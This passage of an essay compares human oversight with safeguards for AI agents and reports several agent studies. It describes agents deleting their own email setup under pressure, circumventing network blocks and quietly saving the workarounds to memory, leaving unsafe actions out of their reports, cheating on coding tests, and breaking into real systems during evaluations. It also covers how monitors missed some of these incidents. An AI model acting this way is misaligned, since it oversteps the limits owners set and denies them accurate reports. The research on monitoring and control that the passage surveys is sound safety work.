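Philosophers usually define autonomy as living by one's own reasons and motives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, 2003). Early feminist writers distrusted this ideal because it seemed to describe a self-sufficient person, unaffected by relationships (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). Others have since tried to save the ideal with a theory of relational autonomy, which holds that people depend on others both to develop and to keep the ability to govern themselves.

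Anderson connects this with the extended will. *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* treats the ability to carry out one's intentions as a part of autonomy that others can support. On this view, the man whose wife keeps his wages until Saturday would be more autonomous because she helps him do what he had decided to do.

Other people can also weaken the ability to cope. According to Christman (2021), people debating paternalism usually overlook that interfering with someone can affect whether they are autonomous in the first place. If the retired man's wife had managed his pills for ten years, he might have forgotten how to do it himself, and her help would then have looked necessary. The Virginia judge who told Jenny Hatch's guardians to prepare her to make her own decisions was trying to avoid this.

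Some philosophers go further and make good social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that this backfires when conditions are bad. For example, a woman whose husband bullies her would lack autonomy by definition, which could give officials an excuse to overrule her too. The more modest claim, that other people help cause and maintain autonomy, avoids this problem and is easier to test.

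Relational autonomy makes it even harder to divide the credit between people and their surroundings. If parents taught someone self-restraint, they may deserve part of the 18 to 32 points for self-restraint in the table. But an ability learned from other people doesn't necessarily still depend on them, just as a woman whose father taught her to swim can still swim after he dies. The argument about coping depends on whether adults need others to keep their self-restraint. The Australian studies of separation and bereavement suggest that most adults manage fairly well after losing one important person, but the studies couldn't show what happens to someone who loses everyone.

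### Who watches the watchers?

The wife, the doctor and the judge are human too. If nobody can cope without oversight, each of them needs an overseer, who needs another, and so on without end. Some people must therefore be competent on their own, and defenders of the trait view can argue that individual competence also explains the coping that was credited to oversight.

Part of the answer is that oversight can be mutual. Two climbers who check each other's knots don't need a third to check them both. This works if each is better at checking the other's knot than their own, or if they at least tend to make different mistakes.

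Research on personality partly supports the idea that people see others more clearly than themselves. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) asked 165 people to rate themselves and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. The study tested a theory that people are better judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, while others are better judges of traits that people badly want to have or not have, such as intelligence. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that people's views of themselves on such traits had almost no relationship to reality, with some overrating themselves and others underrating themselves. Close friends were often even more flattering, but they still gave higher ratings to those who deserved them.

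A man's view of whether he drinks too much is probably distorted in the same way, so his wife may be the better judge. But she may not know that he is thinking of suicide, because that is an inner state he can hide. Overall, Vazire concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them.

Another reason to be cautious about applying these results to self-damage is that the friends were good at ranking people, whereas a wife has to decide whether her husband's drinking has reached the point where she should act. If she thinks too well of everyone, she could correctly rank him as the heaviest drinker she knows and still believe he is fine. Four friends also rated each of Vazire's participants, and several opinions together are usually more accurate than one.

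The climbers may still do better together if their mistakes differ. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl tested how well people's self-ratings and ratings by those close to them predicted everyday behaviour, and found that each added information the other lacked. This supports the reply to the regress. But friends and spouses often share habits and beliefs, so they will make some of the same mistakes.

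Records can correct mistakes that everybody makes. Nobody at Washington State's insurer needed unusual self-knowledge to spot the opioid deaths. The research on self-knowledge also depended on records, because the researchers needed an independent measure to tell who was right when people and their friends disagreed. Somebody still has to keep the records honestly, read them and persuade others to act.

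The objection is correct that some individual competence is necessary, because some people, some of the time, have to recognize a danger and act on it. But this requires much less than the ability to look after oneself alone for a lifetime. A doctor who drinks too much can still spot a dangerous prescription, and the patient's wife may tell the doctor to stop drinking.

### What human survival can prove

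Hutter's argument that people with false beliefs about the soul have mostly got along fine relies on observations of people who had families, neighbours and customs. These people belong in the right-hand column of the invented table. If we knew only that 2% of self-restrained, supervised people harm themselves each year, we couldn't tell whether the figure without supervision would be 3% or 35%.

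Even the 8% in the table would matter a great deal over a lifetime. If the yearly risks stayed the same for 30 years, the shares who avoided serious self-damage throughout would be

$$0.98^{30}\approx55\%\ \text{with both},\qquad 0.92^{30}\approx8\%\ \text{with self-restraint alone}$$

A difference of six points a year from oversight would determine whether most people got through three decades unharmed, even though it might look small.

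Hermits are the closest we have to evidence of how people cope without oversight, but they grew up among other people, who taught them what was safe to eat. They also chose to live alone, perhaps because they were unusually good at it, and we hear little about those who died early on. Researchers have also studied people who lose a spouse or reach the drinking age, but these people lose only one layer of oversight.

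A population can also survive even when some of its members don't. A village can last for centuries while some of its people drink themselves to death every year, and the others may learn from those deaths. Human history therefore shows that populations of people who misunderstand themselves can cope when their members watch over one another. That history isn't enough to show whether any one of those people would have coped alone.

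## Do AI agents damage themselves, and who catches it?

Anyone can leave an AI agent running unsupervised on a server to see what happens, but doing the same to a child would be cruel. A current agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each agent had its own virtual computer with a command line, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, operating instructions and long-term memory in text files, and the agent can rewrite any of them. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex also start each session by loading text files that they can edit.

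Such an agent can therefore damage what it relies on to decide what to do next. It usually can't reach the model itself, which runs on a company's computers, so the anvil problem would apply to the files and tools around the model. An agent can lose a function by deleting a tool it needs. It can corrupt its memory by writing down something false or erasing something true. Its behaviour can also drift if its notes gradually lead it away from what its owner set it up to do. Drift is especially hard to notice because the agent may still finish its tasks as well as ever.

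### How Ash lost its email

One of the six agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash agreed. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie told it to delete the email containing the password.

Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It suggested some partial fixes, and when Natalie kept pressing, it said it could reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone.

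The reset had erased only the setup on Ash's own machine. The email was still on the provider's server, where Chris found it, but Ash could no longer use its mail. "You broke my toy," Chris wrote, and reinstalled the mail software by hand. The next day, Ash posted "Nuclear options work" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Chris did most of the correcting. He *noticed* the failure by looking in the mailbox instead of relying on Ash's report, and he could easily *judge* it because he knew what the mail was for. Nobody *intervened* in time. Ash had sensibly asked for confirmation, but from Natalie, who didn't own the account and wanted the email gone. Chris then *restored* the software, which presumably also *handed back control* of the mail to Ash.

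The reset was self-damage because Ash destroyed its own ability to use email, but Ash had outside help. The episode is therefore better evidence of how easily other people can talk an agent into harming itself than of what Ash would have done alone.

In another case, Ash published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them, Alex, complained and dismissed each remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted names, email addresses and descriptions of research from its memory, then agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete the whole memory file. It kept promising to leave for more than an hour, until Chris told it that the server was Ash's and it could stay.

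Owners can overreact too. One owner panicked after seeing two agents reply to each other, apparently without end, and shut down an agent called Flux. In fact, a person had been prompting the two agents every few messages.

Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make these agents fail. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they happen.

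### Harmful change without an attacker

Natalie and Alex put pressure on Ash, but an agent can also change for the worse during ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful change in an agent that updates itself. They studied four ways this can happen: an agent can retrain its own model, add to its memory, make or download tools, or rearrange its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

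In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies. Refusals fell from 99.4% of requests without the strategies to 54.4% with them, while what the researchers counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates how much more dangerous it became.

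Nobody had planted anything in the agent's memory. Refusing doesn't fix a software bug, so its notes were presumably full of advice on getting things done, with little about when to decline. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without considering whether it fits the new case.

A single lucky result can teach an agent a harmful habit. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to give refunds to earn high ratings, and its safety score had fallen sharply. A human clerk could learn the same habit, but a manager would probably see the refunds in the accounts.

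The researchers also tried simple fixes, mostly extra instructions. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions.

| What the agent changed | Measure | Result | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers after self-training | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | Fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Downloaded projects with hidden malicious code refused | 7.3% for the best model | 69.0% |
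| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | Fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the repairs fully restored an agent's original level of safety. The repair for tools looks the most successful, but the agent still accepted about three in ten malicious projects. Shao and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, scanning new tools for weaknesses and having a second model check them before each reuse.

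### Newer models and their notes

The newest models in that study date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, to see whether notes from harmless sessions would later mislead them.

An agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and gave the agent a task with much higher stakes, such as making a $1.2 million payment to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of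 task.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. Let *H* be the original session, *m* the note, and sc the set of situations that each properly covers. The agent makes its mistake while writing if the note covers situations that the session didn't:

$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus\mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\varnothing$$

The agent can also write a suitably narrow note and then apply it too widely. To separate this error from writing too broad a note, the researchers gave some agents the full transcript of the original session instead of a note. The transcript contained the user's exact words, yet it still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% in the same two models. Notes usually did more harm. A model that judged 599 of them rated 93% as broader than the user's instruction. According to one note, which ended with "Just proceed," the user did not want to confirm actions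 such as deletions.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary users will have such trouble, because the researchers chose tasks where the notes shouldn't apply. But they show that a careful model can stop being careful after writing itself a one-sentence note. The user who said "no need to check with me" would have little reason to read that note.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that updated their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that couldn't. With every model tested, the self-updating agents failed some safety tests that the agents that couldn't update themselves passed. The researchers had searched for such tests, so the result shows that an agent's own updates can make it unsafe, but not how often this happens.

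The self-updating agents usually completed more tasks as well, so an owner who checked only task completion would tend to keep the harmful updates. Safety testing may not be enough either if the agent helps choose which updates to keep. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a test can record every update and still miss drift, because the standard for choosing updates may have changed too.

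Putting an agent's old instructions back may not be enough to reverse drift once somebody has noticed it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a researcher replaced an agent's cautious description of itself with a more decisive one and let it build up memories. When the researcher restored the cautious description but left the memories, the agent remained more decisive than it had been originally. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents whose memory has gone wrong, unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memory. So restoring an agent may mean deleting what it has learned, including the useful parts.

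### What agents do when something breaks

Agents can also damage the computer they work on while trying to get past an ordinary error. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and introduced errors, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load. In 64.9% of 2,000 such runs, an agent did something unsafe that the researchers rated medium or high in severity. Agents didn't mention about half of these actions in their final reports.

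Most of the unsafe actions threatened other people or the owner's privacy more than the agent itself. In 912 runs with GPT-5, the researchers counted 192 cases of agents contacting outsiders without permission, 66 of agents trying to gain extra privileges on their own machine, and only 13 of agents changing access controls or, in some cases, just planning to. These figures combine runs that used different software around the same model, and the software had a large effect on what the agents did.

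An agent's error can alter its own memory. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 was looking for a file that didn't exist, found that the network blocked certain sites, and stopped. The researchers had switched on a mode that makes the agent continue until it reaches its goal, so it resumed, got around the block, and saved instructions for the workaround to its persistent memory. It told the user about the workaround but not the saved instructions, which it could follow in later sessions.

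*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes that operating systems have programs that check for damaged files but that the agents it examined had nothing similar for corrupted memory files. Such a program would catch a half-finished edit more easily than the saved workaround, which was accurate and neatly written. To catch the workaround, somebody would have to decide that the agent shouldn't have it.

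### Can a model tell that something has changed it?

If an agent could recognize its own damage, it could at least call for help. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight fairly small models while they worked, left it unaltered in comparison runs, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Given one altered and one unaltered run, the models' answers would have identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, which is no better than chance.

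A simple statistical test of the models' internal activity could still detect the alteration, with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model that Ferrara trained to report such alterations was correct in all 200 of its trials.

This resembles poor insight in people, except that psychosis impairs judgement, whereas these models seem never to have learned to report this kind of change. That makes the models' problem look easier to fix. Unlike psychiatrists with a patient, engineers can train a model before anything goes wrong, or read the signal directly without asking the model.

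In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), each time one of 19 models wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. All 19 became less certain of their next words. Some often remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been replaced. The models attributed the odd words to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. Someone with psychosis may also explain away the evidence, as the man in an earlier example did when he decided that his sister was working with the neighbours. The test was difficult, though, because the program kept replacing words even in the models' complaints.

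Larger models may do better. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) cites work in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 often detected that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal activity, and could name it. But in its own tests, the ability appeared in models of two or three billion parameters, within the range of sizes that Ferrara tested. Ferrara's study and *IFT* used different alterations and questions. These differences may matter a great deal, because *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model can hold the signal without showing it in its answers, and that better prompts greatly improve detection.

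Some researchers doubt that this is real self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether models observe their own states or merely react to something irregular. The distinction matters for theories of mind but less for catching self-damage, because a model that could only report that something was wrong would still give its owner a reason to look.

An agent's memory changes all the time, whereas a model's internal activity is rarely altered outside laboratories. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes a small study in which researchers altered an agent's notes partway through tasks it had completed successfully without interference. When they changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. When they changed a fact while the web pages supporting the original were still in view, the agent often caught the error. But once it had cleared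 its working context and continued from its notes alone, it never recovered from a false fact, having discarded the only evidence that could have corrected the error.

Better self-knowledge wouldn't help much there, because the agent needs the original evidence. The researchers suggest saving each fact with a pointer to its source, so the agent can check it again. Agents may also need to be more suspicious of what they retrieve from memory. When researchers planted harmful content in agents' memories for the security test *AgentCanary* (2026), many agents appeared to trust whatever they retrieved. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models sometimes notice words that someone else has inserted into their side of a conversation. However, they often return to their own view without mentioning the insertion, so an owner could miss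 both the tampering and the model's correction.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI models can report that further training has made them harmful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models made harmful this way described themselves as more harmful, and that their self-descriptions changed back after researchers retrained them. This is better insight than many psychiatric patients have. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that what such models report about themselves can differ from how they behave, depending on the subject of the training. Asking a model whether it has become harmful is easy and sometimes informative, but a reassuring answer is weak evidence that it hasn't.

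### Agents that recover

Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. In one of the *Agents of Chaos* tests, Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, it worked out what had happened and ended the conversation. Ash had correctly diagnosed the confusion from outside but did nothing about it.

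Agents didn't always fix problems they recognized. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs that would run forever. Asked what would happen if it monitored ten files this way, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and that the programs would be hard to stop. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version of the monitoring setup.

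Memory can also help an agent avoid getting stuck. *Don't Lose the Thread* compares two agents based on the same model, one of which could save facts as it verified them. On one multi-step question, the agent without notes identified the wrong company on its fifth turn, spent more than thirty turns on searches based on that mistake, and gave up. The agent with notes found the answer. Across 150 such questions, the ability to save notes and clear old material raised the share of correct answers from 22.7% to 30.7%. An owner who wiped an agent's memory to prevent drift would lose some of this benefit.

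It is less clear that newer models damage themselves less. The best evidence that they do comes from another experiment by Liang and colleagues. Agents first spent ten sessions correctly updating out-of-date software tests, then faced programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Their notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, only from 18% to 19%.

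Notes did affect Fable 5 elsewhere. With notes from sessions in which users complained that earlier feedback had been too soft, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes. On the cheating test, newer models before Fable 5 had also done worse than older ones, with notes affecting Sonnet 5 more than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 more than Opus 4.7. Jha and colleagues found that five of their 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and that letting a model think for longer did not help. A more capable agent is better at getting around obstacles, including those meant to protect it.

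## What would AI agents need in place of families, doctors and guardians?

People usually hand work to an agent so that they can stop thinking about it, so an agent's owner notices less than a wife who sees her husband at breakfast every day. The agent also has no relatives or workmates to notice what the owner misses. For it to be corrected, somebody has to arrange each of the five steps in advance.

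### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, makes payments and keeps notes, and its instructions require it to ask the bookkeeper before paying into an unfamiliar bank account. In March the bookkeeper tires of its questions and tells it not to ask about the weekly flour bill. The agent notes that regular suppliers need no confirmation. *The Memory Trap* (Liang et al.) reports overbroad notes of this kind. Later notes build on this one, and by August the agent often pays a familiar supplier's invoice into an unfamiliar account without asking. Nobody has complained, because the accounts have all been genuine so far.

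*Noticing* requires evidence that doesn't come from the agent, because the agent writes its weekly summary using the same faulty notes. The bank could tell the bookkeeper about every payment to a new account. Every week, a program could also copy the agent and its notes into a test system where no money moves, and give the copy 20 invented invoices with changed bank details. Washington State's insurer similarly noticed the opioid deaths from records that didn't depend on the prescribing doctors' opinions.

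*Judging* requires a record of the agent's healthy state. Suppose that in March the agent asked about 95% of the invoices with changed details, and that this share then fell by two percentage points a week, reaching 55% after 20 weeks. A program that compared each week with the week before would probably never raise the alarm, because two points is less than half an invoice in a test of 20. The program has to compare August with March, and the bakery has to keep the March notes and results where the agent can't edit them.

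A difference from March doesn't prove damage, just as an unwise decision doesn't prove that a person lacks capacity. The agent may have learned, correctly, that the flour mill changed banks in May. The bookkeeper could ask the agent to explain itself, but such explanations can mislead even experts. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It said the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation, because they had written so in their reasoning. The company later reran the models from points partway through, with altered evidence. In September it concluded that their reasoning had been biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based only on what they wrote.

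The bakery can use this method in a way doctors can't with patients, by giving the same invoice to two copies of the agent, one with the suspect note and one without. If only the copy without the note asks the bookkeeper, the note is very likely the reason the other copy didn't.

*Intervening* requires somebody with the authority to pause the agent quickly, before anyone is certain what is wrong. The bookkeeper could have the power to stop payments for two days, after which the owner would decide whether to extend the pause. Pennsylvania's emergency detention works similarly. The mill may stop delivering flour if nobody pays it during the pause, so somebody has to be ready to pay the bills by hand. The agent also needs to know who can approve its actions. Ash, the agent that wiped its own email setup, did ask for confirmation, but from someone who didn't own the account.

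Software can sometimes do the first three steps at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to get out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works for dangers that engineers can describe in advance, but it would help the bakery less because each payment there looks ordinary.

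*Restoring* requires saved versions. If the bakery has 128 nightly copies of the notes, it doesn't have to test them all. It can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the turning point, and repeat. Each test halves the number of candidates, so it needs

$$\log_2 128 = 7$$

tests. This assumes that the agent stayed unhealthy once it became unhealthy. Because this agent changed gradually, the owner also has to decide how much drift is too much.

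To remove all the bad advice, the bakery would have to restore the notes from before the bookkeeper's remark in March. That would also erase the mill's new bank details, so somebody has to check the later notes and put back those from a reliable source. The *Layered Mutability* experiment suggests that rewriting the instructions without changing the notes might not be enough. Restoring an earlier version also won't recover money that has gone to a fraudster.

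*Handing back control* requires a rule for returning the agent's permissions. At first it might only prepare payments for the bookkeeper to approve, then make small ones itself, and eventually make them all. The bakery needs to know how many clean payments are enough. If the agent wrongly pays a fraction *p* of the suspicious invoices, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

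$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Sixty payments without an error are good evidence only that the agent's error rate is below about 5%. Good evidence that it is below 1% would take 300. Only invoices with changed bank details count, because the agent never had trouble with the others. A small bakery might receive five such invoices a year, so it would have to test the agent mostly on made-up ones.

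Guardianship usually continues until somebody persuades a judge to end it, which is bad for people because they lose their freedom while they wait. For a bakery's agent, it seems better to let permissions expire unless somebody renews them, since as far as anyone knows the agent doesn't suffer from the delay. But the delay does burden the bakery's bookkeeper, and someone who has to approve every payment by hand will eventually stop reading the requests.

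### How late developers notice

AI companies have far more staff and better records than a bakery, but they still notice some things late. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell the police.

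Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers, and says that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls persistence.

Anthropic took longer to find one of the more serious break-ins, which happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of runs with internet access, and staff came across them only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. An outsider's request for records evidently helped the company find what its own search had missed.

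Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At this scale, a monitor that raised a false alarm on only one transcript in a million would still raise about 480 false alarms, while the four incidents involved just seven runs. People who dismissed alarms too readily could dismiss a real one.

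The company's tests before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company later tested new monitors on the incidents. One would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake, but others would have caught it. This supports using several monitors that look at different evidence.

### Can agents watch one another?

People can't read 481 million transcripts, so the obvious remedy is to have agents watch other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent that uses the same model.

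In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tried out each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge cost $500. The agents had one goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and another of keeping the average cost below $1,000. They could not meet both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost, on average, at least

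$$\frac{27\times 4000+73\times 500}{100}=\$1{,}445$$

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders who couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five and one for the two weaker models. This pattern of larger gaps for stronger models did not hold on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's good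 behaviour alone, or in one team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They had separate reviewers check each coder's work, had the coders review one another, and had the manager review everyone. They repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of this reliably helped. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task, but only with the two strongest models.

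It worked better when the manager named a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. This helped most of the models on the sepsis task, though some more than others. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Even then, Opus 4.6 teams scored 8 points lower than a single agent on the news task.

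Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it would miss sick patients, or to try to fix it once they knew. The table shows how much better each arrangement did than an ordinary team, before and after statistical adjustment for those three behaviours.

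| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | After adjusting for testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Testing and discovery account for about 30%, and trying to fix the problem accounts for most of the rest, which suggests that teams failed more at intervening than at noticing. But this split depends on the order in which the researchers added the behaviours, a problem that also arises when dividing credit between self-restraint and oversight. The labels also came from another Claude model that had been given each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The link between these behaviours and safety was weaker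 on the news task.

The safety document hardly changed how often teams tested their programs, so it probably made each coder more cautious within its own part of the job.

The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree. It is harder to excuse agents that saw a harm and did nothing because it fell outside their part of the job. In a family, a wife might say nothing about her husband's tablets because she assumes the doctor is keeping track, while the doctor assumes that she is. In Pennsylvania, emergency detention also passes a person from one stranger to the next, but the law states who must act at each stage. The bakery should likewise name one person who is responsible for the whole agent and can change any part of it.

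All the agents in a team used the same model, and all the models were versions of Claude. The study therefore didn't test whether mutual review would work better if the reviewer were a model from another company, which might make different mistakes.

### Rules outside the agent or order inside it

A safety lead is only one role in one team. Some researchers would go further and build institutions for agents, like the courts and registries that exist for people.

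Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, doubt that training alone can guarantee how a model behaves. A model may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, or ignore its safety rules when they get in the way. Agents that behave well alone may also collude when they interact. The researchers would therefore put the rules, monitoring and sanctions outside the agent. They would set these out in a governance graph, a formal map of who may act, what overseers can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence.

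The idea is that an agent should do best by complying, whatever its goals are. In the simplest case, if breaking a rule gains the agent *g*, overseers catch it with probability *p*, and the penalty costs it *s*, then complying pays when

$$p\times s>g$$

If overseers catch one violation in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter violations. South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme instead tested people often and kept penalties short.

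A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), tested this in a simulated Cournot market, where sellers choose how much of each product to supply and prices fall as supply rises. If each seller leaves some products to the others, they can all keep prices high, even without an explicit agreement. The experiment compared AI sellers under no rules, under a written instruction not to collude, and under rules that a system enforced while they traded. The enforced rules were set out in a published file and accompanied by a log that nobody could alter afterwards. The sellers divided up the market less under the enforced rules than under either alternative.

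This is encouraging, and it resembles the South Dakota result, since most drink-drivers already know they shouldn't drink and drive. But sanctions suit collusion because the colluders gain from it. The bakery's agent gains nothing by following its bad note, and a penalty can't deter a mistake the agent doesn't recognize. The log would be more useful in that case because it would preserve a record of the agent's healthy state that the agent couldn't rewrite.

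*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven principles and draws on research into human institutions, including how communities manage shared resources and how scientists correct one another.

1. *Shared contributions.* Anyone who benefits from a common resource must help maintain it.
2. *Accountable authority.* Those who make decisions give recorded reasons, and others can appeal.
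3. *Separate functions.* An institution separates jobs that need different standards, such as producing work and evaluating it.
4. *Independent judgement.* Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and record their views before seeing anyone else's.
5. *Criticism and correction.* Every result stays open to challenge, and a correction reaches later work that relied on the error.
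6. *Human direction.* People decide the aims and the acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue them.
7. *Adaptation.* The institution learns from experience and revises its own rules.

Törnberg's main example is science by AI agents. For example, an agent's operator might have to earn credits by reviewing other papers before submitting a new one, though this could produce many superficial reviews. The paper describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies five of the principles.

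The fourth and fifth principles matter most for self-damage. A reviewer from another model family might not have the weakness that Srinivasan's teams may have shared. Restoring the bakery's agent means tracing every later note that relied on the bad one, as the fifth principle requires for a scientific record. Törnberg also wants identifiable people or organizations to be accountable for what agents do, because an agent that its operator can copy or replace has no lasting reputation to lose.

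Törnberg doesn't assume that what works for people will work for agents, and proposes testing the principles by placing matched groups of agents under different rules, which researchers can't do with families. They could also run the same agent a thousand times with and without an overseer to measure how it copes alone, a measurement that is almost always missing for people.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes relying less on outside correction. Chai imagines a city without property rights or traffic laws, which would need a policeman at every transaction. In a city with good rules, most people behave well because it serves them better than behaving badly, and the police can concentrate on the exceptions. Chai thinks training models through human feedback is like building the city without these laws.

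The alternative is to build an AI out of five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources and receive more when they perform well. The link between the rules and exploration modules, for example, penalizes unchecked exploration. People would still choose the modules, set the parameters and monitor the system.

This approach is attractive when agents vastly outnumber the people who could supervise them. But it amounts to giving the agent more self-restraint, which self-damage can destroy, as alcohol does. In Chai's design the system learns the strength of the links between modules, so the link that restrains exploration could drift. Chai accepts that no institution can guarantee good behaviour and aims only to make misbehaviour disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, but someone outside the agent still has to do some of the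 detecting and correcting.

Chai's argument is also theoretical, and applying it would require a different kind of AI from the language models that run most agents today. An outside log, a named overseer and a reviewer from another company could work with existing agents, so they are the better place to start. Better internal design could later reduce how often the overseer has to step in.

### Why ask a model to accept correction?

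An agent that resists correction can defeat most of these arrangements, so developers try to train models to accept correction. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, and to put this above even its broader ethical judgement.

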